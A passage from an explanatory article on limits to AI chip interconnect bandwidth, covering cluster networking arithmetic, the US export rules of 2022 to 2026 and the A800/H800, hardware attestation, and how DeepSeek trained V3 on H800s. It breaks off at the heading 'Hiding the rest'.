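# Limits on how AI chips may be connected, and how rewiring could exceed them

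## How AI chips are joined into clusters, and what a limit on connections restricts

Limits on AI chip connections are laws, licence conditions and proposed technical controls that restrict how AI accelerators exchange data. An AI accelerator is a chip made for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Training a leading model takes far more computing than one chip can supply in a reasonable time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips as an example of the scale at which the leading developers work.

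Chips that train a model together have to combine their results every few seconds, and they sit idle when they can't do so quickly. A government that wants to prevent very large training runs can therefore limit the connections between chips instead of taking away every chip. The United States has limited connections in different ways through its export controls since October 2022, and researchers have proposed stricter limits for treaties. How well these limits work depends on whether inspectors can verify what the parts connecting the chips really are, and on how much data future training methods will have to move between chips.

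### The path from chip to chip

The fastest route between two accelerators is a direct link inside a server or a rack. NVIDIA's version is NVLink. Wiring each GPU to every other one becomes impractical as the group grows, so the links run to switches, chips that pass data from one port to another. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the NVL72 series, the switches sit in their own trays, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes. The newest of these racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 36 switches, and according to NVIDIA any GPU can reach any other through a single switch at the same speed. Software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

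NVIDIA lists NVLink at 900 GB/s per GPU for its Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell and 3,600 GB/s for Rubin. The Rubin figure is somewhat uncertain because NVIDIA marks its NVLink specifications as preliminary and lists 3,000 GB/s in its data sheet for the finished rack.

A server also contains a general-purpose host processor, which loads data and starts jobs. The host usually connects to accelerators through PCIe, the standard used for plug-in cards in desktop computers. Sixth-generation PCIe carries 256 GB/s, about a fourteenth of what NVLink carries on Rubin. Rubin racks also have a faster route to the host, an NVLink variant called NVLink-C2C, which carries 1,800 GB/s. Data can leave an accelerator by either route without using the links that connect it to other accelerators, so a rule that covers only those links does not restrict the host routes.

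Data going to another rack pass through a network adapter, a card or chip that puts them on the data centre's network, and then through cables and one or more network switches. NVIDIA's current adapter, the ConnectX-9, supplies 1.6 Tb/s for each Rubin GPU. The matching switch chip, Spectrum-6, has 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. Over longer distances the cables are optical fibres, usually with a transceiver at each end. A transceiver is a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. NVIDIA's newest switches do this conversion inside the switch package, without plug-in modules. NVIDIA also sells a version of its network for joining data centres in different places, so a cluster can span more than one building.

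These links, adapters, switches and cables make up the interconnect. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other and slower links, or none, to chips outside the group. An NVL72 rack is a pod by this definition even when no law applies to it.

Connection speeds are easy to misread because makers of chip-to-chip links quote gigabytes per second (GB/s), while makers of network equipment quote gigabits per second (Gb/s). A byte is eight bits, so an 800 Gb/s adapter moves 100 GB/s. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists the ConnectX-9 at 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), eight times NVIDIA's figure of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s).

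Bandwidth figures can also differ by a factor of two depending on whether they cover one direction or both. NVIDIA's figures for NVLink and PCIe add the traffic in both directions. Network speeds usually cover only one. The 1.6 Tb/s figure also seems to be one-way, since NVIDIA's data sheet for the rack lists 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU in both directions together, or 225 GB/s each way. The adapter would provide 200 GB/s of that, and the GPU's share of another network chip in the same tray probably provides the other 25. A legal threshold in GB/s is ambiguous unless the text specifies whether it applies to one direction or to both combined.

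| Connection | Speed as usually quoted | One direction only |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Rubin generation, per GPU | 3,600 GB/s, both directions | 1,800 GB/s |
| NVLink, Blackwell generation, per GPU | 1,800 GB/s, both directions | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe, sixth generation | 256 GB/s, both directions | 128 GB/s |
| ConnectX-9 adapters, per Rubin GPU | 1.6 Tb/s | 200 GB/s |
| ConnectX-8 adapter (previous generation) | 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s |
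| Basic Ethernet cable | 1 Gb/s | 0.125 GB/s |

When both speeds are measured the same way, a Rubin GPU exchanges data about nine times faster inside its rack than outside it. Developers arrange their training runs around this difference.

### What the chips send one another

A language model consists of layers, each holding some of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the system calculates the direction in which each parameter should change, then updates them all. The full set of corrections is called the gradient and has one value per parameter.

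An example model has about 100 billion parameters and 80 layers. It represents each token as a list of 10,000 numbers, called activations, as the token passes from layer to layer. Every number in this example takes up 2 bytes.

In data parallelism, each pod holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. The copies must stay identical, so the pods have to average their gradients before the next step. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that each pod sends one complete gradient and receives one complete average. In the example, that is 200 GB each way per step, regardless of how much text the pod has processed in that step. The volume is large, but the exchange happens only once per step, and the system can begin sending some layers' gradients while it is still computing others.

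Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers: one pod holds layers 1 to 10, the next holds 11 to 20, and so on. Activations pass forward between pods and the corresponding gradients pass back, at 20 kilobytes per token in each direction. A batch of 100,000 tokens produces 2 GB of traffic each way, a hundredth of the data-parallel figure. Traffic grows with the number of tokens, so a batch ten times larger would produce 20 GB each way. Later pods also sit idle until earlier ones send them output, which developers mitigate by splitting the batch into small portions, and a model with 80 layers can have at most 80 stages. Still, pipeline parallelism can run over a fairly slow link, so a regulator who considers only data parallelism when setting a speed limit is likely to set it too high.

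Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of the same matrix and computes a partial result, and the chips must add these results together before any of them can continue. This usually happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so an 80-layer model needs 320 exchanges per step. With 100,000 tokens, each exchange involves 2 GB, so every chip sends at least 640 GB per step. That takes about a third of a second over NVLink at 1,800 GB/s in one direction, but more than three seconds over a network adapter at 200 GB/s, and the chips have little other work to do while they wait. NVIDIA builds circuits into its NVLink switches that add the partial results in transit. NVIDIA says these circuits cut the traffic from such operations by up to half and shorten tensor-parallel execution by up to a fifth.

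Distance also matters, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. A data-parallel run can easily absorb one such delay per step, but 320 of them would add 1.6 seconds to each step.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another pattern of traffic. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which may sit on different GPUs. The destination of the data varies from token to token, so every chip sends short bursts to every other chip. NVIDIA presents this traffic as a main reason for connecting all 72 GPUs of a rack at full speed.

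Large runs combine these methods. Tensor parallelism normally stays within the fastest links, while pipeline and data parallelism run over the slower network outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how Meta's engineers, when training a large language model, chose how to divide the work based on the bandwidth and delay between GPUs. A developer facing a legal limit on bandwidth would likewise divide the work to suit that limit, so it has to be tight enough to remain effective after the developer adapts.

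### What a slow link costs

Suppose a pod computes for T seconds and must then move D bytes over a link of speed B before it can start the next step. The transfer takes D/B seconds. The share of time the pod spends computing is therefore

T / (T + D/B)

and N such pods working together deliver N times that share of what one pod could do alone. T covers everything that happens inside the pod, including its internal traffic. B has to be the speed in one direction if D counts the data in one direction.

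For the model of 100 billion parameters, D is 200 GB. Suppose each step takes 5 seconds of computing. With links of 400 GB/s, the transfer takes half a second, so the pods compute for 5 of every 5.5 seconds, about 91% of the time. With links of 1 GB/s, the transfer takes 200 seconds, so they compute for 5 of every 205 seconds, about 2.4% of the time. A hundred pods therefore do the work of about 91 on the fast links and between two and three on the slow links, where it takes 41 pods to match a single pod training on its own.

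A slow link therefore slows a large training run but doesn't make it impossible. Scher and Thiergart want to make large-scale training prohibitively slow, and suggest a hundredfold slowdown as a target. In the example, a link of 0.4 GB/s would achieve this. That is about three times as fast as a basic Ethernet cable, but only a five-hundredth of what the ConnectX-9 adapters supply to a single Rubin GPU, so the limit would have to be far below the speed of the networks that developers use for large training runs.

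The formula assumes that computing and communication happen one after the other. In practice developers overlap them as far as they can, and with perfect overlap a step lasts as long as the slower of the two. The run on 400 GB/s links then loses no output, while the run on 1 GB/s links improves from 2.4% to 2.5% of full output. The threshold is D/T, which is 40 GB/s here. Above it, extra speed adds very little output, so a cap that leaves a chip with several times that speed will hardly reduce output. Well below it, halving the speed almost halves the output.

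The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each chip or to each pod. The chips in a pod can each send part of the gradient, in which case B is the combined bandwidth of all their outward links. Under a cap of 1 GB/s per chip, a pod of 72 chips could send 72 GB/s. The transfer would then take less than three seconds, and the pod would be computing 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% under a cap of 1 GB/s for the whole pod.

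The regulator sets B, but the developer can influence T and D. Larger batches increase T by lengthening the computing between exchanges, and compression reduces D by shrinking the gradient. Low-communication training takes both changes much further than ordinary training does. The figures above apply to a developer that doesn't change how it trains in response to the limit.

### What a rule can limit

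The same formula helps distinguish the different kinds of connection limit. A link-speed cap lowers B. The US export rule of October 2022 is an example, since it controlled powerful chips only if their links reached 600 GB/s. The government dropped that criterion a year later and, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), replaced it with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Scher and Thiergart propose a different kind of cap that allows full speed inside a pod but only very low speed across its boundary.

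Limiting a chip's permitted peers lowers N. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish two designs. The first is a fixed set, in which the chips in a pod can exchange data at high speed only with one another. The second is an adjustable cap on the number of peers or the total link speed, which a regulator or another authorised party can raise or lower after the sale. Permitted links may be as fast as the manufacturer can make them.

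The remaining kind of rule caps the computing power of everything that is connected, roughly N times the power of one pod, and lets the operator choose the links. US law expresses computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Under the US rule of November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Capacity in "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads counts towards the total. Some rules combine criteria. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud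 providers to report on clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second that also had networking of 100 Gb/s.

A limit on computing power per chip is easier to administer than a limit on connections, because an official can check it against a data sheet before the chip leaves the factory. A cap on the speed of a chip's own links shares this advantage, but rules about peers and totals do not, since they concern what the buyer builds afterwards. A limit per chip has two drawbacks. It restricts a university laboratory with eight accelerators as much as a company with a hundred thousand, and buyers can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Ansari points out that export controls assume such aggregation can be prevented but do not themselves provide the means to prevent it. Limits on connections restrict aggregation directly. O'Gara and colleagues find them attractive because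 smaller-scale training could continue, as could inference, the everyday use of a finished model.

Inference still works under the limit because it needs so little traffic between pods, provided that the model fits inside one. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, for Meta's model Llama 3.1, a gradient is about 1.5 million times larger than the text going into and out of a pod. They also argue that an inspector can check cables, switches and camera footage without seeing a developer's code, data or model, which makes the arrangement easier for rival states to accept. The arrangement is also easy to reverse if circumstances change, but this is a weakness too, because a government that decides to leave the agreement can reverse it just as easily.

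The main argument against a connection limit is that it may not be effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that low-communication training removes the premise behind bandwidth limits. Ansari counts enforcement built into chips among the mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Without such enforcement, a limit on peers or on connected computing power depends on declarations and inspections. The declared layout may then differ from the effective cluster, meaning all the chips that can usefully work on one job.

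### Attestation

To compare the two, a regulator needs evidence from the equipment itself. Attestation is a signed statement by which a device proves its identity and what firmware (the built-in software that controls it) it runs. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, preferably in a separate security module, then keeps the private key and shares the public one. It takes measurements, for instance of the firmware now loaded, and signs them with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the device signed the measurements and that nobody has altered them since, and can compare them with a list of approved versions. The proof depends on keeping the private key secure, because an attacker who extracts it can sign false measurements.

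Some current network hardware has this feature. NVIDIA lists secure boot, firmware authentication and device attestation among the functions of its ConnectX-9 adapter. A plain copper cable has nowhere to store a key. An unattested component is any switch, adapter, cable or other part that offers no such proof.

One unattested part can undermine much of the proof that other parts provide, because no single device has information about the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a host processor can detect its own PCIe and network connections but may lack any information about the layout beyond them, and that adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. Cluster-management software does map the whole cluster, but it does so for the operator, the party under inspection, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it to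 resist tampering. For example, an accelerator might truthfully attest that it runs approved firmware and that its link ends at a switch. If the switch is unattested, the regulator still does not know whether eight chips or eight thousand are connected to the other side of it.

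## The US export threshold of 600 GB/s and the A800 and H800

The first US limit on connections between AI chips applied to each chip separately, so applying it did not require knowing what a chip was connected to through a switch. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, announced that exporters would need a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and fast links to other chips. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links but nearly the same computing power for AI.

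### The test of October 2022

US export controls sort goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips that met two conditions. Applications for licences to export these chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

One condition was based on processing performance, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since many chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, and scores 4,992 either way. Exporters had to use the figure for dense matrices.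 Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a matrix because they are zero.

The other condition was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more. This rate adds the traffic in both directions, as NVIDIA's NVLink figures do, so the two are directly comparable. The A100's NVLink speed is exactly 600 GB/s. Both thresholds were therefore at or just below the A100's specifications, and the test covered that chip, its successor the H100 and a few competitors.

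Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that the restrictions applied only to chips that exceeded very high performance thresholds and could also send information very rapidly to other chips. She said the bureau had chosen this scope to minimize the effect on commerce. But because a chip had to meet both conditions, one whose links totalled less than 600 GB/s stayed outside 3A090 no matter how much computing power it had.

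### Which links counted

The transfer rate covered "all inputs and outputs" to or from other chips except volatile memories, which lose their contents when the power goes off. An accelerator's main memory is volatile. Without the exception, the test would have been meaningless, because an A100-class chip exchanges about 2,000 GB/s with its own memory, more than three times the threshold.

The entry names neither NVLink nor PCIe. Host processors and network adapters are chips and not volatile memories, so on a plain reading the PCIe connection counts. Exporters seem to have been unsure, because one asked the bureau to explain how to calculate the rate over all inputs and outputs. The totals below include PCIe, at 64 GB/s for the fourth generation (used by the A100 and A800) and 128 GB/s for the fifth.

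| Chip | NVLink | PCIe | Total | Processing (threshold 4,800) | Under 3A090 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s | 4,992 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 4,992 | No |
| H100, server module | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | 15,832 | Yes |
| H800, plug-in card | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s | 12,104 | No |

Leaving out PCIe changes none of the four results, but it does affect how much faster NVIDIA could have made the Chinese versions. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that NVIDIA had left room for a 500 GB/s model the following year. With PCIe included, such a chip would have totalled 564 GB/s in the A100's generation, which was allowed, but 628 GB/s in the H100's, which was not.

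Counting every route also covers the host connections, which a limit on accelerator links alone would leave open.

Exporters had to assume the highest processing and transfer rates that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The rule largely left out the equipment between chips. When a commenter asked about parts for routers and switches, the bureau answered that it had never intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch meeting the parameters for computers would not be subject to them. A Chinese buyer of permitted chips could therefore acquire switches without regard to this test. No switch could make a chip's own links faster, but the test did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect.

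### The A800 and the H800

NVIDIA had some warning. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reports that NVIDIA and its competitor AMD disclosed in late August 2022 that the US government had restricted their advanced chips. NVIDIA said the limits could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter.

In November Lee reported for Reuters that Chinese computer sellers were advertising an unfamiliar NVIDIA product, the A800, and NVIDIA confirmed that it was an alternative to the A100 for customers in China. A distributor's specifications listed a chip-to-chip rate of 400 GB/s. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide for Lenovo servers, confirms that figure and lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the same as the A100. The A800 therefore still exceeded the processing threshold,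 and it escaped the licence requirement only because its links were slower.

The H800 did the same for the H100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H100 as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau and directs customers there to the H800. Lenovo Press gives an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s for the plug-in card. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its models on the version mounted directly on a server board, also gives 400 GB/s for that version, down from the H100's 900 GB/s. Press reports disagreed about the H800's link speed when it appeared.

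NVIDIA also removed nearly all of the H800's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, leaving 0.8 trillion operations per second. Scientific simulation relies on 64-bit arithmetic, and a separate part of the 2022 rule used it to define a supercomputer, but AI training hardly needs it. At 16 bits, Lenovo lists the card at 1,513 trillion operations per second with the zero-skipping assumption, or about 756.5 trillion without it. Multiplying the lower figure by 16 gives 12,104. The rule therefore let China buy a chip with more than twice the computing power of the A100 while blocking the A100 itself.

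The slower links increased the time chips needed to exchange data. In the example of the model with 100 billion parameters, tensor parallelism required each chip to send at least 640 GB per step. NVLink carries 300 GB/s in one direction on the A100 and 200 GB/s on the A800, so sending 640 GB takes 2.1 seconds on the A100 and 3.2 seconds on the A800. The difference is larger for the later pair, because the same transfer takes 1.4 seconds on the H100 module and 3.2 seconds on its H800 equivalent. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee quotes, called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

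Lam worked only from the specifications. The bandwidth cut affected only traffic inside each server. The network adapters that link servers normally connect by PCIe, and NVIDIA could meet the threshold without slowing PCIe. Data and pipeline parallelism between servers could therefore run as fast on A800s as on A100s. A developer could also reduce the slowdown inside each server by relying less on tensor parallelism.

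### What NVIDIA disclosed about the cap

NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". This wording closely follows ECCN 3A090, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled transfer rate. Under that rule, a chip that its owner could speed up with new software would have counted at the higher speed.

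The statement included no technical description or test results. HotHardware guessed that the chip had a lock similar to LHR, the limiter NVIDIA had used to make its gaming cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. NVIDIA declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

NVIDIA said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, which means October 2022 at the latest, even if it was using its own financial year. That left very little time to design and manufacture a new chip in response to the October rule, or even to the August warning. The schedule therefore supports Lam, who thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. If he was right, it probably contained all of the A100's link circuits, with some of them disabled.

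How hard it would be to restore the disabled links depends on how NVIDIA disabled them. A manufacturer can permanently cut off some of a chip's links by burning fuses inside it. It can instead use firmware that doesn't start them, in which case the limit is only as secure as the key that signs the firmware. It can also leave some links unconnected on the package or circuit board, where a well-equipped workshop might try to restore them. NVIDIA's assurance rules out a change made by programming but doesn't address physical modification. The rule didn't address it either, since it exempted any chip that lacked the threshold speed and could not gain it through programming.

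A regulator could have asked for better evidence, such as a description of the mechanism or a signed report generated by the chip listing its active links. The 2022 test required neither. NVIDIA's public assurance is evidence only that the company, which risked penalties if it was wrong, believed customers could not remove the cap with software.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped link speed

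Pressure to change the rules came from Congress as well as from the department's own review. In July 2023 the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) asked the Commerce Secretary to tighten the October 2022 rules. The department announced new rules on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended an earlier rule with the same main title, says the bureau had learned of more chips that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already controlled. The passage cites no benchmark, so it is unclear what the bureau counted as nearly comparable. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it removed "interconnect bandwidth" because of public comments, recent technological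 developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security.

Neither explanation names the A800 or H800, but a senior US official said that the tighter controls would target both chips, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that the bureau had removed the parameter NVIDIA had designed its products for China around. Fierce Sensors' *Biden rules would hurt advanced chip sales to China by Nvidia, others* reported that Intel had done something similar on a smaller scale.

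In the 2023 document, the bureau told the commenter who wanted the transfer rate explained that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. This is probably a drafting error, because the new thresholds in the same document don't include the transfer rate and the bureau confirmed its removal in its announcement.

The new rule quickly affected sales. NVIDIA's securities filing about it listed the A800 and H800 among the chips that now needed a licence (the filing is reproduced in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*). By 26 October 2023 Lenovo Press had marked its A800 products as withdrawn.

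### Total processing performance and performance density

The new test measured total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is essentially the old processing measure under a new name. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define "operations", and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote the technical notes. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024). A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.

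The A800's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. If it uses the same 826-square-millimetre die as the A100, its performance density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.04. Both figures exceed the main 2023 thresholds for those measures.

| TPP | Performance density | Category from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a, the most restricted |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
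| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Exporters needed a licence to ship chips in category 3A090.a to China and to a longer list of other countries. For shipments of 3A090.b chips to China, they could instead notify the bureau, which had 25 days to object. The rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800.

The bureau added density to address aggregation, in which a buyer matches a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. If a designer divides the A800 into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800. But each also has a third of the silicon, so its density is still 6.04 and it remains in the most restricted category. If the A800 is divided into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,248 and none is restricted, but the buyer has to connect four times as many chips to get the same computing power.

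In 2022 the bureau measured how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Oddly, it stopped doing so in 2023, even though it was more worried than before about buyers combining chips and this speed determines how well they can be combined. By using the density measure, the bureau in effect assumed that buyers would find a way to connect them.

### Link speed in later rules

A transfer-rate threshold remained in a less important entry, ECCN 3A991.p. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes this entry, which the 2022 rule also introduced, as covering chips with at least 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. It is used for anti-terrorism controls on a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The 2023 rule amended a technical note to the entry, but its explanation of the amendment doesn't mention changing the 150 GB/s threshold.

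Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the new thresholds as a signal to chip designers not to develop high-performance products for China, because the rules would eventually be extended to cover them. NVIDIA kept developing chips for China anyway. Its next one, the H20, kept NVLink at the full 900 GB/s but reduced computing power, the reverse of the H800. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its die is the size of the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 would also have passed the 2022 test, which exempted any chip that fell below either the computing threshold or the interconnect threshold.

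US export policy briefly took link speed into account again in April 2025. NVIDIA said in a securities filing that the government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It sent the requirement to NVIDIA in a notice, without publishing a number like the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s that other manufacturers could design around.

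The conditions for selling the H200 use other measures. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Source Code's *NVIDIA HGX H200*, a reseller's listing, gives the H200 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which is again the rate when the chip can skip zeros. Halving that rate to remove the effect of skipping zeros, then multiplying by 8 bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, so the H200 meets both limits.

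The same listing gives the H200's bandwidth as 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe. The total of 1,028 GB/s is far above the 2022 threshold, and the chip's TPP is more than three times the old processing limit. In 2022 a chip with these specifications would have faced a presumption of denial. The 2026 limit counts only a chip's traffic with its own memory, which the 2022 test excluded. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip can run a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory. It is a poor measure of how well thousands of chips can train a model together.

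### Whether the criterion was worth keeping

The argument for a link-speed criterion is that it spared chips poorly suited to large clusters. The 2023 rule dropped that criterion, and NVIDIA's list of products caught by the rule includes the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and the L40 and L40S, data-centre cards for graphics and for running trained models. None of the three has NVLink. Their only connection is fourth-generation PCIe at 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the old threshold, so the 2022 rule would not have covered them however much computing power they had.

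The bureau tried to limit this side effect by exempting chips outside data centres and using a notification procedure for more powerful gaming cards. Both measures depend partly on how a product is designed or marketed, which is a less reliable guide to its usefulness in a cluster than the speed of its links. An industry association quoted by Fierce Sensors warned that overly broad controls would encourage foreign customers to buy elsewhere. The association had a commercial interest in arguing this, but the controls' effect on the RTX 4090 is a fair example of the breadth it criticised.

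The case against the 2022 version of the criterion is stronger. The threshold ignored computing power, although a faster chip needs faster links to keep it busy, so a chip of any strength passed if its total was 599 GB/s. The threshold was also much too high to prevent large clusters. In the example of the 100-billion-parameter model, slowing training a hundredfold would require a limit of about 0.4 GB/s in one direction for a whole pod, while a single H800 could send 200 GB/s over NVLink alone. DeepSeek's later success in training on H800s is consistent with the threshold having been too high.

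The bureau could have lowered the threshold, but not very far, because the criterion adds up all of a chip's connections. PCIe alone accounts for 128 GB/s on a Hopper card, and the card needs it to receive work from its host. If the rule had allowed only that much and no NVLink, tensor parallelism would have been much slower, since 640 GB takes ten seconds to move at 64 GB/s in one direction. But a server with eight such cards could still send up to 512 GB/s to other servers if its adapters kept pace. The 200 GB gradient in the example would then take 0.4 seconds to send, after five seconds of computing. A developer could have divided the model by layers inside the server and kept training. A data sheet can't show whether a buyer will use the PCIe connection to bring in text for the next batch or to send gradients to another building.

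## DeepSeek's H800 cluster: what a slower link cost in practice

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and described in detail how it had trained the model on H800s, which NVIDIA could sell in China without a licence until the 2023 rule took effect. V3 is the best-documented test of what a capable developer can do under a link-speed cap. There is no run of the same model on uncapped H100s to compare it with, so any figure for the cap's effect is an estimate.

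### The cluster

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. NVLink connected the chips inside each server, and InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, connected the servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the NVLink speed as 200 GB/s in one direction, of which about 160 GB/s was achievable. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s network adapters, which provided 50 GB/s for each chip, or about 40 GB/s after allowing for small messages and delays.

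Zhao and colleagues present the eight adapters as compensation for the slower NVLink. But *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), another DeepSeek paper, describes one adapter per chip as comparable to the setup in NVIDIA's own H100 servers. DeepSeek's network between servers was therefore probably about as fast as an American customer's, and the cap slowed only the traffic inside each server. An H100 can send data nine times faster inside its server than outside it, while an H800 can send it four times faster.

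V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took DeepSeek 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

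### Reducing the traffic

The cap most clearly affected tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. DeepSeek instead divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more data, so DeepSeek saved memory elsewhere, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results rather than storing them.

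Spreading the experts created a lot of traffic between servers. In most layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The system has to send the token's activations to the chips holding those experts and bring the results back. DeepSeek estimated that computing and communication would take about equal time, so if they had happened one after the other, the chips would have spent only about half their time computing.

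DeepSeek reduced this traffic partly by changing the model. Each of the eight servers held 32 of a layer's 256 experts, and each token could go to experts on at most four servers. A token bound for several experts on one server crossed the InfiniBand network once, and the receiving chip then forwarded copies over NVLink. In the worst case, this cut the number of crossings from eight to four. The four-server limit alone saved less on average, because eight experts picked at random would be on only about 5.3 different servers. The limit restricts which experts a token can use, which could make the model slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the routing for its effect on accuracy, but the only figure they give is for low-precision arithmetic.

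DeepSeek reduced the traffic further by lowering precision. Activations usually take up 2 bytes per number. DeepSeek sent them to the experts in FP8, a 1-byte format, but kept the returning results at 2 bytes for accuracy, so the round trip took 3 bytes per number instead of 4. In trials on two smaller models, the error measure with FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of a 2-byte version's. DeepSeek also tried a more elaborate compressed format but dropped it because encoding and decoding could have added 50% to 100% to the communication work.

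Published figures allow an estimate of the combined effect. V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, and each number takes 3 bytes for the round trip, so a round trip to four servers moves 4 × 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 86 kilobytes. Training passes forward and backward through 58 layers with experts, for a total of about 10 megabytes per token. With 63 million tokens in each step, each of the 2,048 chips sends roughly 300 GB per step, which takes under eight seconds at 40 GB/s. With eight crossings per token and 2-byte numbers in both directions, each chip would have sent about 820 GB. That would have taken 20 seconds, about as long as the whole training step, which Zhao and colleagues measured at 19.9 seconds.

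### Hiding the rest

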